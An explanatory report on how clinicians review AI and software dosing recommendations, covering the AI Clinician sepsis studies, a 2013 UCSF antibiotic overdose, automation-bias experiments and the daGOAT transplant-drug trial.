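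Jeter and colleagues raised the same objection to the AI Clinician in 2019. When they rebuilt a model of this type, the evaluation usually scored a policy of giving no drugs higher than the doctors' treatment. In their published reply, Komorowski and colleagues pointed out that a no-drug policy matches only patients who received no drugs, who were the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician could not be benefiting in the same way because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave, and added that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of doctors had chosen the dose it recommends. They also objected that Jeter's team had used its own model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both drugs.

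The reply is a fairly good answer to the charge that the AI Clinician scores highly just by selecting untreated patients, but the no-drug result still shows that the method can give a high score to a policy no doctor would use. The 5% threshold is also low. In the other 237 states, at most one doctor in 20 had given the recommended dose, and patients who received several unusual doses in a row may have differed in ways that weren't recorded. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that evaluating a policy on past records is very difficult, and called the system "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

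### What clinicians did with unfamiliar advice

For *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues rebuilt the AI Clinician from newer records and showed its advice to 24 intensive care clinicians at a US hospital system. Fifteen were senior doctors, three were doctors in specialist training, and six were advanced practice providers, such as nurse practitioners. Each worked through four real patients' records on a video call while thinking aloud.

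The first case came without advice and the second with a one-sentence recommendation. The third added a chart of the measurements that had placed the patient in a particular state. The fourth replaced the chart with five treatments ranked by estimated value, and showed how often past clinicians had chosen each. The researchers picked moments when the model disagreed with what clinicians had most often done.

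Participants chose whether to raise, lower or keep the dose of each drug. Their choices matched the model's on both drugs about 42% of the time with advice and 33% without it. The sample was too small to show whether the advice caused the difference.

The recordings showed that participants responded to the advice in four ways. Seven ignored it, usually because they had already made up their minds. Two relied on it, accepting at least part of it every time. Three accepted or rejected it as a whole, mostly deferring to it when they were unsure. The largest group, of twelve, negotiated. One of them agreed to start a vasopressor, then noticed that the patient had received no fluid and decided to give some as well. Another thought the vasopressor reasonable but wanted to try fluid first and wait a couple of hours. A simple acceptance rate would count both responses as rejections, although both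 clinicians had clearly taken the advice into account.

Clinicians dismissed some advice because they wanted information that the model didn't have. Eleven mentioned bedside tests, such as raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether more fluid would help. The model's doses also looked strange. Its five fluid levels came from dividing up past doses, many of them small, so the third level was only 75 mL over four hours. One participant compared this to "sprinkling water on her". Several clinicians were unwilling to commit to a risky treatment for four hours without checking its effect.

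Eight participants expected the model to follow the usual guideline of giving fluid first and adding a vasopressor if blood pressure stays low. They were suspicious when it went straight to a vasopressor. But some evidence supports starting vasopressors early, so they may have rejected sound advice. The study can't show whether they did, because nobody knows the correct treatment for these patients.

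### How far advice moves a dose

Nagendran and colleagues measured how the AI Clinician's advice affected the doses doctors chose. They gave 86 intensive care doctors 16 cases each on a computer, the first four for practice. For each case, the doctors set doses of fluid and vasopressor for the next hour. Some cases came with no advice, while others showed what past doctors had given similar patients, the AI Clinician's recommended doses, or those recommended doses with an explanation.

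Fluid prescriptions from doctors who saw the AI's doses differed by an average of 90 mL an hour from those of doctors who saw the same patient without advice. Vasopressor prescriptions differed by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute (mcg/kg/min). The differences were almost the same when the AI's doses came with an explanation (85 mL an hour and 0.05 mcg/kg/min). They were smaller when doctors saw past doctors' doses (70 mL an hour and 0.04 mcg/kg/min), and were not statistically significant. These figures count changes in either direction, so they measure how much the advice affected prescriptions, not how closely doctors followed it.

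The doctors weren't keen on the software. Trainees rated their likelihood of using such a system at an average of 2.55 out of 5, and consultants rated theirs at 2.16. A favourable attitude to AI did not significantly predict how close a doctor's doses were to the recommended ones. As with the nurses in Zürich, clinicians' opinions of a system poorly predicted its influence on them.

### Deliberately unsafe doses

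The computer experiment did not include deliberately unsafe advice. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) included such advice in a simulated intensive care unit, with a patient mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse.

Thirty-eight intensive care doctors each treated six simulated patients with sepsis. For each patient, they did an examination, prescribed both drugs for the next hour, saw a recommendation and prescribed again. They then said whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically, the decision a doctor faces in a veto design. The researchers wrote all the recommendations themselves. Each doctor saw four safe recommendations and two that were extreme overdoses or underdoses. One unsafe recommendation was a dramatic increase in vasopressor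 for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure.

Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, so about 13 of the 76 would have gone ahead. The paper's abstract gives the rejection rate as 92%, but this includes cases where doctors asked for a senior opinion without stopping the dose. Doctors had wanted a senior or second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw any advice, so some of these requests may have been about a difficult patient rather than a suspicious dose. But requests rose to 57% after unsafe advice, which suggests the advice itself caused some concern.

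Doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. These were not necessarily mistakes, because the doctors' own first prescriptions varied widely and they could want a different dose from a safe one the AI recommended. But false alarms matter more when unsafe advice is rare. If 10 of every 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, doctors behaving as they did in the experiment would stop about 8 of the 10, along with 287 of the 990 safe ones. About 97% of the doses they stopped would be safe, and after a few weeks they might well become less inclined to intervene.

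An unsafe recommendation can affect the next prescription even if the doctor stops it. Doctors changed at least one dose in 46% of all cases after seeing the advice. They changed fluid doses by an average of 80 mL an hour after safe advice and 40 mL an hour after unsafe advice. They changed vasopressor doses by 0.01 mcg/kg/min after safe advice and 0.08 mcg/kg/min after unsafe advice. The influence of safe and unsafe advice did not differ significantly when measured by weight of advice, which is how far doctors moved from their initial dose towards the recommended one, as a share of the gap between the two.

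A doctor who moves only a small part of the way toward an unsafe recommendation can still change the dose substantially. For example, a doctor who would have given 0.10 mcg/kg/min, sees a recommendation of 0.60 and settles on 0.18 has moved only 16% of the way but raised the dose by 80%. Festor and colleagues found that the doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to be those who asked for a second opinion, so a senior colleague might have caught some of these changes.

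Junior doctors, with less than five years' intensive care experience, asked for help far more often than senior doctors (70% compared with 28%). They stopped slightly fewer unsafe recommendations (79% compared with 83%), though this difference could be due to chance, and the two figures aren't quite consistent with the overall rate of 83%. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, were persuaded and agreed to an unsafe dose.

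### Whether explanations helped

An explanation could reveal a bad recommendation by showing that the reasons for it don't fit the patient. In the simulation, the screen showed four explanations beside each dose: how much better the AI rated it than the alternatives, its predicted effect on the risk of death, the measurements that mattered most, and the past cases that had most influenced it.

The doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of the 38. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) counted fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. The AI screen drew an average of 962 fixations in unsafe cases and 704 in safe ones. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommended dose. Each explanation averaged 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, a difference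 that could be due to chance in such a small sample.

Doctors didn't look back at the chart or the monitor more often after unsafe advice either. They had already examined the patient and chosen a dose, so they may simply have noticed that the recommendation was far from their own.

The experiment was a limited test of explanations. Each patient's safe and unsafe doses came with identical ones, so it can't show whether an explanation tailored to an unsafe dose would help doctors notice the problem or make the dose more convincing. Doctors rated the explanations 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4, but their ratings of the four types were unrelated to how much they looked at them. In the earlier computer experiment, doctors' ratings of the explanations also did not predict how closely they followed the advice. Sivaraman's 2023 study found that the chart of measurements made the advice seem more useful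 but did not make clinicians more likely to agree with it.

### Weak advice in difficult cases

Real software is more likely to give mediocre advice than absurd advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, using a newer model that compares each patient with similar past patients and ranks twelve treatments by predicted risk of death. On the records of 6,928 patients, the model's policy scored better overall than the original doctors' treatment. But the overall score hid that this advantage shrank significantly, and may have reversed, in patients with abnormal readings in several organ systems or a wide variety of plausible treatments.

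The researchers then gave 228 US critical care physicians up to six difficult cases, one of them without advice. A panel of five sepsis experts had rated every possible treatment. The table shows how often the physicians chose an optimal treatment and how often they would have done so by always following the advice.

| Advice shown | Optimal choices | If always followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |
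| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three kinds of advice significantly improved physicians' performance compared with no advice, though physicians did significantly better with a single recommendation than with a list of options to avoid. Sivaraman and colleagues stress how far physicians given the single recommendation outperformed it (56.3% to 31.8%). But physicians without advice outperformed it too, so this gap is not in itself evidence that those who saw the recommendation noticed its faults.

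How physicians adjusted the advice is better evidence. When the single recommendation was poor, they chose a neighbouring treatment, one step away on the dosing grid, 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% without advice. When it was good, they did so less often than physicians without advice. When the advice was poor, the neighbouring treatments were also much more likely to be optimal than those further away. Still, the share of physicians choosing exactly the recommended treatment rose from 8.0% to 26.8%, and the rise was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor.

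### From the simulator to a ward at night

The Imperial simulation made unsafe doses unusually easy to catch. They were extreme, they made up a third of all recommendations, and the doctors knew nobody had tested the system on patients in real time. The doctors also had to choose their own dose first, which gave them something to compare with the recommendation. They saw one patient at a time, with no time pressure, and spent an average of 5.4 minutes on each case. A tired doctor covering a unit at night may see the software's dose before working one out, and may have other patients waiting.

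The help that doctors asked for in the simulation may also be harder to get at night. Asking for it was enough for a case to count towards the 92%, and the junior doctors relied on it heavily. Festor and colleagues suggest that some tools may suit junior doctors only when they can consult a senior colleague.

A real ward also has safeguards that the simulation lacked. Doctors usually set a blood pressure target and leave the nurse to adjust the vasopressor, so an excessive dose may become obvious on the monitor before it does much harm. Doctors can also re-examine the patient an hour later. Too much fluid is harder to spot because the damage may take longer to appear. The 83% therefore can't be treated as an estimate of how many unsafe doses doctors would stop on a ward, where the figure could be higher or lower.

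Testing on patients has moved slowly. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) describes a safety assessment of the AI Clinician by Komorowski's group, based on four clinical hazards. In 2023 the group reported that a prospective evaluation was under way, but in 2025 it said such systems had not yet been deployed in clinical practice. Researchers were also still working on basic design choices. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025), for example, examines how often a model should make a decision. In October 2026, Sivaraman and colleagues wrote that it remained unclear whether these systems would improve decisions in practice.

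A bedside trial would have to deal with the partial acceptance seen in the 2023 interviews. If doctors take the fluid advice, delay the vasopressor and change both doses, the patient's outcome is weak evidence about the policy the developers tested on past records. But the trial would show what happens when doctors use the software, which past records cannot show. Festor and colleagues cite an alert for acute kidney injury that performed well on past data but worsened patients' outcomes when hospitals used it.

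## When human review misses a wrong dose: a 2013 overdose and the experiments on automation bias

In the sepsis simulation, doctors assessed the unsafe doses alone. On a ward, a pharmacist and a nurse can also catch one. But at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) in 2013, a doctor, a pharmacist and a nurse all let through an order for about 38 times the intended dose of an antibiotic. They were using an ordinary electronic record system with no AI.

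Robert Wachter, a UCSF doctor who studies medical errors, interviewed the staff and built his book *The Digital Doctor* around the case. The patient was a 16-year-old boy with a rare immune disorder who had come in for a colonoscopy. At home he took one tablet of Septra, a common antibiotic, twice a day.

### How one tablet became 38½

The boy's doctor, a resident (a doctor in specialist training), had already ordered the Septra once when a pharmacist asked her to change the dose to 160 mg, or one tablet. The order screen kept the unit from the first order, milligrams per kilogram, according to *Hope, hype and harm at the dawn of medicine's computer age* (Salber, 2015). When the resident typed 160, she ordered 160 mg for every kilogram of the boy's weight. He weighed about 38½ kg, so the order came to 6,160 mg, or 38½ tablets.

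The software showed the resident an overdose warning, and she closed it. She had dozens of unfinished tasks and assumed it was another trivial alert, according to Wachter's account in EyeWorld (2017), a magazine for eye surgeons. *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer on AHRQ's patient-safety website PSNet, reports that colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts".

The pharmacist also received a warning and dismissed it. In a Lean Blog interview, *Bob Wachter on The Digital Doctor, Patient Safety, and Lean in Healthcare* (2015), Wachter describes four pharmacists working in a space the size of a camper van while alerts about other drugs came up. The order also looked right at a glance because 160 was the number the pharmacy had asked for. Seegert (2015) reports in *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* that staff saw the number they expected and missed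 the unit.

In earlier years, a technician would have counted out the tablets from a jar. Wachter thinks that person would probably have stopped about halfway and asked the pharmacist what was going on. UCSF's $7 million robot packed the full dose. The robot counted more reliably than a technician, but it meant nobody in the pharmacy handled the pile of tablets.

The last staff member to check the dose was a nurse who had worked at the hospital for ten months and was covering an unfamiliar ward. She had given this drug only as a liquid or through a drip. According to GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016), she thought the dose seemed large and considered asking the head nurse, who was busy. She also wondered whether the boy was in a research study. Then she scanned the first tablet's barcode. The scanner compares a tablet with the order, so it confirmed the drug and showed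 that 38 more tablets were due. The nurse told Wachter that the systems around her kept signalling that the order was right.

The boy might have objected himself, but his mother had told him he would probably have to take a lot of pills before the procedure, so he swallowed them all. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing. He survived but spent about an extra week in intensive care.

### Several checks that depended on each other

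Almost every check compared the dose with an earlier step in the process. The pharmacist recognised a number, the robot filled the order, and the scanner confirmed that the tablets matched the order. None of these steps compared the order with the dose the boy took at home, which would have exposed the error immediately.

Reviewers let more wrong doses through when they trust earlier checks than when they check independently. Suppose three people review each order, and each misses 20% of wrong doses when checking independently. All three then miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of wrong doses. If the second and third people mostly trust whoever came before, and miss 80% of the wrong doses that reach them, 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 12.8% get through. That is 16 times as many, even though three people still approve every order.

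The same pattern has occurred outside San Francisco. PSNet describes a case in which a resident mistakenly prescribed a patient 500 mg of phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, three times a day. The resident overrode an alert, the hospital pharmacy probably missed or overrode another, and the community pharmacy did not question the prescription. The patient had temporary symptoms of poisoning.

Despite these cases, Wachter says in UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015) that patients are far safer with computers than without them. *The downsides of automating health care* (Skeptical Scalpel, 2015), citing Wachter's book, notes that a paper order could take up to 50 steps to reach the patient. Some of those steps introduced errors, such as misread handwriting.

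### Why doctors dismiss correct warnings

Wachter's *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* reports that doctors at UCSF received about 30,000 computer alerts a month and pharmacists about 160,000. Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop responding to warnings after seeing too many. It is partly a reasonable response, because most prescription alerts have no clinical importance and dismissing one unread usually does no harm. *Improving Patient Safety by Combating Alert Fatigue* cites an estimate that doctors override 90% of medication alerts, and a study in which it took 331 alerts to prevent one drug injury.

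Clinicians seem better at judging when to ignore some kinds of alert than others. PSNet summarises a study of one hospital where clinicians overrode nearly 340,000 alerts in three years. Almost all overrides of warnings about duplicate drugs and allergies were appropriate, but most overrides of warnings about a patient's kidney function or age were not. Kidney function and age can both change the dose a patient needs. The hospital used an older ordering system it built itself, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

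### Experiments with wrong advice

At UCSF, people ignored a correct warning from the software. Researchers have also studied the opposite problem, in which people follow software that is wrong.

Goddard and colleagues tested general practitioners on prescribing scenarios. Some changed a correct answer to an incorrect one after seeing wrong advice, according to *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare*. These are errors of commission. Because the doctors answered before seeing the advice, researchers can distinguish these errors from mistakes the doctors would have made anyway.

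*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) also measured missed problems. Medical students prescribed on a simulated system whose alerts were sometimes wrong. An error of omission meant missing a real prescribing mistake, and an error of commission meant withholding a safe drug because of a false alert. The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally incorrect, and asked them to check a drug reference themselves.

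Despite this instruction, incorrect alerts increased the students' errors by 86.6% compared with having no alerts, while correct alerts reduced them by 58.8%, according to *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare*. The students had difficulty recognising when the software was right and when it was wrong.

Those two percentages give a rough idea of how accurate alerts have to be. For every 100 errors that students would make without alerts, they would make about 41 with correct alerts and 187 with incorrect ones. If 5% of alerts were incorrect, the total would be 0.95 × 41 + 0.05 × 187, or about 48 errors. The software would have to be wrong about 40% of the time before students did better without it. This assumes that students would respond in the same way however often it was wrong, which is doubtful. Still, the calculation shows how software can halve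 the total number of errors while causing some new ones.

Experience reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

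Training in AI is another possible protection. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, recruited doctors from several medical institutions in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course on AI, according to NEJM Clinician. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and were free to consult ChatGPT. One group received error-free suggestions, while the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into some of the other group's suggestions. About 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT, and the group given flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnosis.

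The trial shows that wrong advice can mislead doctors even after a 20-hour course. It doesn't show how much the course helped, because every participant had taken it. It also doesn't show that doctors with the flawed version did worse than they would have done without advice. The comparison group had correct advice, which may have raised its scores and so accounted for part of the gap.

Some of this probably carries over to dosing, especially when a language model explains its recommendation. A fluent explanation can make a wrong dose seem reasonable, just as it can a wrong diagnosis. But a doctor who knows the usual range can spot an extreme dose without following the explanation. Doctors can also measure the effect of many drugs and correct the next dose, which a written case does not allow. A dose that is moderately wrong for a particular patient may still be harder to spot than a wrong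 diagnosis, because the number looks ordinary.

### When review reduces errors

Reviewers can introduce errors as well as remove them. In an invented example, software recommends 1,000 doses, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 12 of the 20 but also changes 10 correct doses to wrong ones. That leaves eight original errors and 10 new ones, so 18 patients get a wrong dose, two fewer than without the review.

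The general formula is:

wrong doses after review = wrong doses missed + correct doses spoiled

Review therefore reduces errors only if the reviewer corrects more wrong doses than they introduce. The reviewer above corrects 60% of wrong doses and makes about 1% of correct ones wrong (10 of 980). The next table shows what would happen if those rates stayed the same while the software became more or less accurate.

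| Wrong doses per 1,000 before review | Corrected | Spoiled | Wrong doses after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 9 | 49 |
| 20 | 12 | 10 | 18 |
| 17 | 10 | 10 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 10 | 12 |

With poor software, the reviewer halves the number of errors. When the software produces about 17 wrong doses per 1,000, review doesn't change the total, and below that rate review increases it. A hospital that kept the same reviewer and bought better software could end up with more than twice as many wrong doses as the software would have produced alone.

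The table counts all errors equally, although some are more serious than others. Preventing one 38-fold overdose could easily justify ten small, harmless changes. Its figures also apply only if a reviewer who doubts a dose replaces it immediately. If the reviewer calls a colleague or repeats a blood test first, a mistaken doubt causes a delay but need not lead to a wrong dose.

The reviewer's rates may also change as the software improves. Someone who checks 50 doses a day would see one error a day if 20 in 1,000 were wrong, but only one every 200 working days if one in 10,000 were. The complacency that AHRQ describes could easily set in over gaps that long. A reviewer who stopped looking would also stop changing correct doses to wrong ones, so the total number of wrong doses could fall, but nobody would catch the rare dangerous dose.

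Experiments provide little information about how large this effect is. In the mammogram study, 30% of suggestions after the first ten were wrong, and in the sepsis simulation a third were unsafe. Both rates are far higher than any hospital should accept from dosing software. To test vigilance at one error in 10,000, researchers would need a huge number of cases, or they would need to plant errors in routine work and have a reliable way to stop them before they reached patients.

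The effort of disagreeing may weaken review further. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who judges a thyroid nodule to be harmless after an AI tool has flagged it as probable cancer. To override the tool, the doctor must document and justify the decision, and may be liable if the tool was right. The paper argues that clinician review can't be relied on as a failsafe. *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) makes a similar case and suggests designing systems that better support people's vigilance.

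### Fewer alerts, hard limits and second checks

Hospitals have tried to reduce alert fatigue by showing fewer alerts. The US Veterans Affairs health system redesigned its alerts and taught primary care doctors how to manage them. PSNet reports a small but meaningful reduction in alerts, which does not show whether fewer patients were harmed.

Deciding which alerts to remove is difficult. Wachter proposes reviewing them one by one and deleting those that people click out of every time, because each useless alert makes the next important one easier to ignore. But in the study of 340,000 overrides, clinicians were often wrong to dismiss warnings about kidney function, so a hospital that looked only at override rates might delete alerts it needs. Software developers also hesitate to remove alerts because they fear liability if a patient is harmed without a warning.

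Showing serious alerts differently from minor ones avoids some of these problems. UCSF's system could not distinguish between them, according to Seegert, so the alert for a 38-fold overdose looked much like one for a trivial excess. Combining measurements can also remove false alarms. In Wachter's example, a heart monitor shows 200 beats a minute whenever a child in intensive care brushes their teeth. If the child's blood pressure has not changed, the reading must be false, but the heart and blood pressure monitors do not share data.

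A hard limit blocks the order entirely, but some systems use a weaker version. *Using a computerized provider order entry system* describes software for children's prescriptions that shows an alert when a dose is outside the permitted range, then requires the prescriber to type the same number again. The developers chose this over asking for a reason because a doctor may have a good reason to exceed the range and still mistype the dose.

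Retyping would probably not have prevented the UCSF overdose, because the resident meant to enter 160 and would have entered it again. Having to type the total, 6,160 mg, would have given her a better chance of noticing the mistake. A hard limit on the total dose would have stopped the order even if she missed it.

But a limit has to allow the largest dose that any patient might legitimately need, so it can stop a 38-fold overdose much more easily than a twofold one. Doctors also need a way to exceed the limit for unusual patients. If they do this every day, the limit becomes another alert that they override routinely.

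Some dosing errors happen after the drug is ordered. PSNet describes a nurse who misread a correct order for 800 mg of phenytoin as 8,000 mg, took 32 vials from three dispensing machines and gave the patient a fatal dose. A limit on ordered doses would not have helped, because the order was correct. Limiting the number of vials the nurse could withdraw might have prevented the overdose, but only if the limit covered all three machines together.

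Changing a default setting can prevent an error that someone would otherwise have to catch. After the phenytoin prescription for 500 mg three times a day, the hospital changed the drug's default frequency to once a day. This makes an accidental overdose less likely, though a doctor who wants the drug given more often must now remember to change the setting.

An independent double check could catch errors that a limit misses. The second person has to work out the dose from the patient's weight, test results and other medicines before seeing the first person's answer. If the two doses differ, both people return to the patient's information instead of automatically choosing one. At UCSF, even comparing the order with the boy's home prescription would have caught the error. Double checks take staff time, and a rushed colleague who simply signs the form adds almost nothing. Hospitals could reserve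 full double checks for drugs with a narrow therapeutic window and for doses far from what the patient normally takes.

Staff also need to be able to act on their doubts. The nurse in San Francisco had noticed the dose was strange, but she didn't want to look foolish and didn't feel she had permission to stop the process. Wachter argues that any staff member should be able to halt treatment while they check, without being penalised if the dose turns out to be right.

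## A transplant trial in which AI prescribed unless a doctor objected

At the Institute of Hematology in Tianjin, China, an AI model prescribed a preventive drug to patients recovering from stem-cell transplants. Doctors and patients could change or refuse each prescription. *Autonomous artificial intelligence prescribing a drug to prevent severe acute graft-versus-host disease* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls the model, daGOAT, a "conditional autonomous AI agent". Unlike the nurse in San Francisco, the doctors had clear permission to object. But it was hard for them to know when to object, because daGOAT combines far more measurements than a person can weigh at once.

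### Predicting an attack by donor cells

A stem-cell transplant replaces a patient's blood-forming cells with a donor's. In graft-versus-host disease, the donor's immune cells attack the patient's body, usually the skin, gut or liver. The severe acute form is a leading cause of death after a transplant. The risk is especially high when the donor's tissue type differs from the patient's, as with a parent or child who shares only half of the relevant markers.

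Liu, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamic forecasting of severe acute graft-versus-host disease after transplantation*, built daGOAT from the records of 584 adults and 45 children who had received mismatched transplants at the institute. About 16% of the adults had developed severe disease. Each day, the model calculates a patient's risk of severe disease starting in the next 14 days:

risk score = b + sum of c for every measurement on each of the last 14 days

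Here b covers facts known at the time of the transplant, such as details of the donor and the procedure. Each c is how much one measurement on one day adds to or subtracts from the score. The same blood count can contribute differently on day 10 and day 25 because the new immune system is still developing. The trial version followed more than 140 measurements (Chen and Gale, 2026, *Physician-complementing artificial intelligence in haematology*), so one score could draw on nearly 2,000 daily values.

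Liu's team measured accuracy as the chance that a patient who will develop severe disease gets a higher score than one who won't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. In repeated tests on adults who had transplants before December 2020, daGOAT's average accuracy peaked at 0.78, on day 23. Among 65 later patients it reached 0.94. That figure is much less certain because, at the usual rate, only about ten of them would have had severe disease. All these patients came from the hospital that later ran the trial.

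The model is also useful for only a fairly short period. For the first two weeks, simpler models that used only facts known at the time of transplant predicted better. By day 24, a quarter of the adults who developed severe disease already had it. A doctor who waits a week to see how a patient does may therefore miss the chance to prevent the disease.

### What the AI decided

The preventive drug was ruxolitinib, a tablet that dampens immune signals. Doctors have reasons not to give it to everyone. It can lower blood counts and make infections more likely. Donor immune cells also help destroy any remaining leukaemia, so suppressing them might allow the cancer to return.

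The model sorted patients into three risk groups, and the protocol set the dose for each group. Syfrah reproduces the registry entries for the completed trial and for a larger one planned for 2026.

| Risk group | Completed trial | Planned trial |
|---|---|---|
| High | 5 mg twice a day | 5 mg twice a day |
| Moderate | 2.5 mg twice a day | 5 mg once a day |
| Low | No ruxolitinib | No ruxolitinib |

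All patients also received standard preventive treatment. Those on ruxolitinib took it until at least day 60 and stopped after day 100. If a patient's neutrophils (white cells that fight bacteria) fell below 0.1 × 10⁹ per litre, doctors could halve the dose or stop it until the count recovered.

The model's "autonomous" prescribing was limited to choosing which of three plans a patient would follow. People chose the drug, the doses and the rule for low blood counts. The cut-offs between the risk groups determine how many people take a drug they don't need for each case prevented. In their 2022 tests, Liu and colleagues counted the top sixth of scores as high risk. The trial's registry entry gives no numerical cut-offs.

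### What a single group cannot show

ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Prevention of Severe Acute Graft-versus-host Disease in Adult Patients*, another copy of the registry entry, lists 115 patients aged over 16, all in one group at one hospital. The trial ran from January 2023 to December 2024. Because it had no control group, researchers can compare its disease rate only with rates among patients treated elsewhere or earlier.

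At the earlier rate of 16%, about 18 of the 115 patients would develop severe disease, though by chance alone the number could easily be anywhere from 11 to 26. A count well below 11 would not prove that the drug worked, for the same reasons as in the before-and-after study of anaemia software, and healthier patients may also have been more likely to join. Counting side effects in one group also doesn't show how many the drug caused, because transplant patients often have infections and low blood counts without ruxolitinib.

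Even if ruxolitinib prevented the disease, the AI's contribution would remain unclear. *Efficacy and safety of ruxolitinib for graft-versus-host disease prophylaxis*, a meta-analysis of fair-quality studies, found severe acute disease in 2.9% of patients who took the drug as a preventive. *Gastrointestinal acute graft versus host disease*, a review, describes a trial by Zhang in patients with aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow. None of those who received ruxolitinib developed severe disease, compared with 15.8% of the control group. These patients differed from those in Tianjin, but the results suggest that the drug may account for much of the reduction in severe disease, regardless of who chooses the patients.

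A hypothetical example separates the drug's contribution from the model's. Of 100 patients, 16 will develop severe disease without ruxolitinib, and the drug prevents three-quarters of cases in people who take it. A model with an accuracy of about 0.78 might select 40 patients, including 12 of the 16. The drug would then prevent 9 cases and leave 7, which is the only one of these results that a trial with one group would observe. If doctors instead gave the drug to 40 patients picked at random, they would reach about 6 of the 16 and leave about 11 cases. Treating all 100 would leave 4. The model's selection therefore prevents about 4 more cases than random selection. Compared with treating everyone, it spares 60 people the drug but leaves 3 more cases.

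The larger trial is designed to randomly assign 438 patients either to daGOAT and ruxolitinib or to standard prevention alone. In May 2026 it had not begun recruiting, and the main results depend on follow-up to the end of 2027. The trial can show whether the model and the drug together are better than no extra drug, but not whether daGOAT selects patients better than doctors do, because the protocol bars doctors in the control group from adding ruxolitinib or other extra preventive drugs on their own judgement. Comparing daGOAT's selection with doctors' would require a third group in which doctors chose who received ruxolitinib.

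### How a filled-in prescription changes the default

In *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription*, Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2026), who include several of the trial's researchers, describe how they think conditional autonomy should work. The AI monitors the patient's data and fills in every detail of the prescription. A doctor who agrees clicks "Submit", and one who disagrees can edit the prescription before submitting it or click "Void".

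The doctor must click on this screen to order the drug, so this is formally advisory dosing, not a design in which the AI prescribes unless the doctor vetoes it. Chen and Gale, who both worked on the trial, also write that current regulations in most jurisdictions require a doctor's approval for anything an AI recommends.

However, the screen still works much like a veto. Normally, a patient gets preventive ruxolitinib only if a doctor thinks of it, decides it is worth the risk and writes the order. Once the AI has filled in the form, a doctor can agree with one click but has to think, and perhaps explain the decision to colleagues, to disagree. A doctor who is undecided about a moderate-risk patient would probably leave a blank form blank but submit a completed one. The default works the other way for low-risk patients, so a doctor who is worried about one has to add a drug that the model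 did not prescribe.

### What a doctor would need in order to object

Suppose daGOAT rates a patient as moderate risk on day 20. She is eating well, has no rash, and her blood tests look ordinary for this stage. Her doctor may be inclined to decline the drug because she looks well, but that is weak evidence that the score is wrong, since the model is supposed to identify patients before they have symptoms.

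A finger-prick test can check a suspicious insulin dose in a minute, but no equally good check exists for the doses in this trial. Liu and colleagues tested two established scores based on blood proteins, using samples from 67 adults about a week after their transplants. Both scores predicted severe disease no better than chance (0.49 and 0.50, where 0.50 is chance).

The doctor can't redo the calculation in their head either. Chen and Gale themselves cite this limit as a reason to use AI. They describe a study in which cancer specialists said they needed 15 facts about a patient to judge whether a transplant was appropriate, but actually used three or four. Yet they also argue that doctors must be competent to evaluate the AI's recommendations, and that this matters more as decisions become more complex. If people can weigh only a few facts at once, it is hard to see how they can evaluate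 a score built from more than 140 measurements.

The two claims are compatible if doctors check something other than the calculation. They can look for a wrong input, such as a blood result from another patient. They can also accept the risk estimate but object to the drug, for example because the patient developed an infection that morning or is taking an antifungal medicine that raises ruxolitinib levels. A doctor might also prefer a different preventive drug. The institute has registered a trial of one, an antibody against CD25, for patients whom daGOAT puts at intermediate or high risk, according to Decentrialz's *Anti-CD25 rhMAb for aGVHD Prevention in High-Risk Adults Using the daGOAT Model*.

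A doctor would need to know how far the patient is from the cut-off, which results are missing, and how often the model has been right about similar patients to question the score itself. Because daGOAT adds up separate contributions, the screen could also list the largest ones. But a short list might mislead, because much of the score may come from many small contributions. This is suggested by the test on later adult patients, where the model needed at least 80% of its measurements to come close to its best accuracy.

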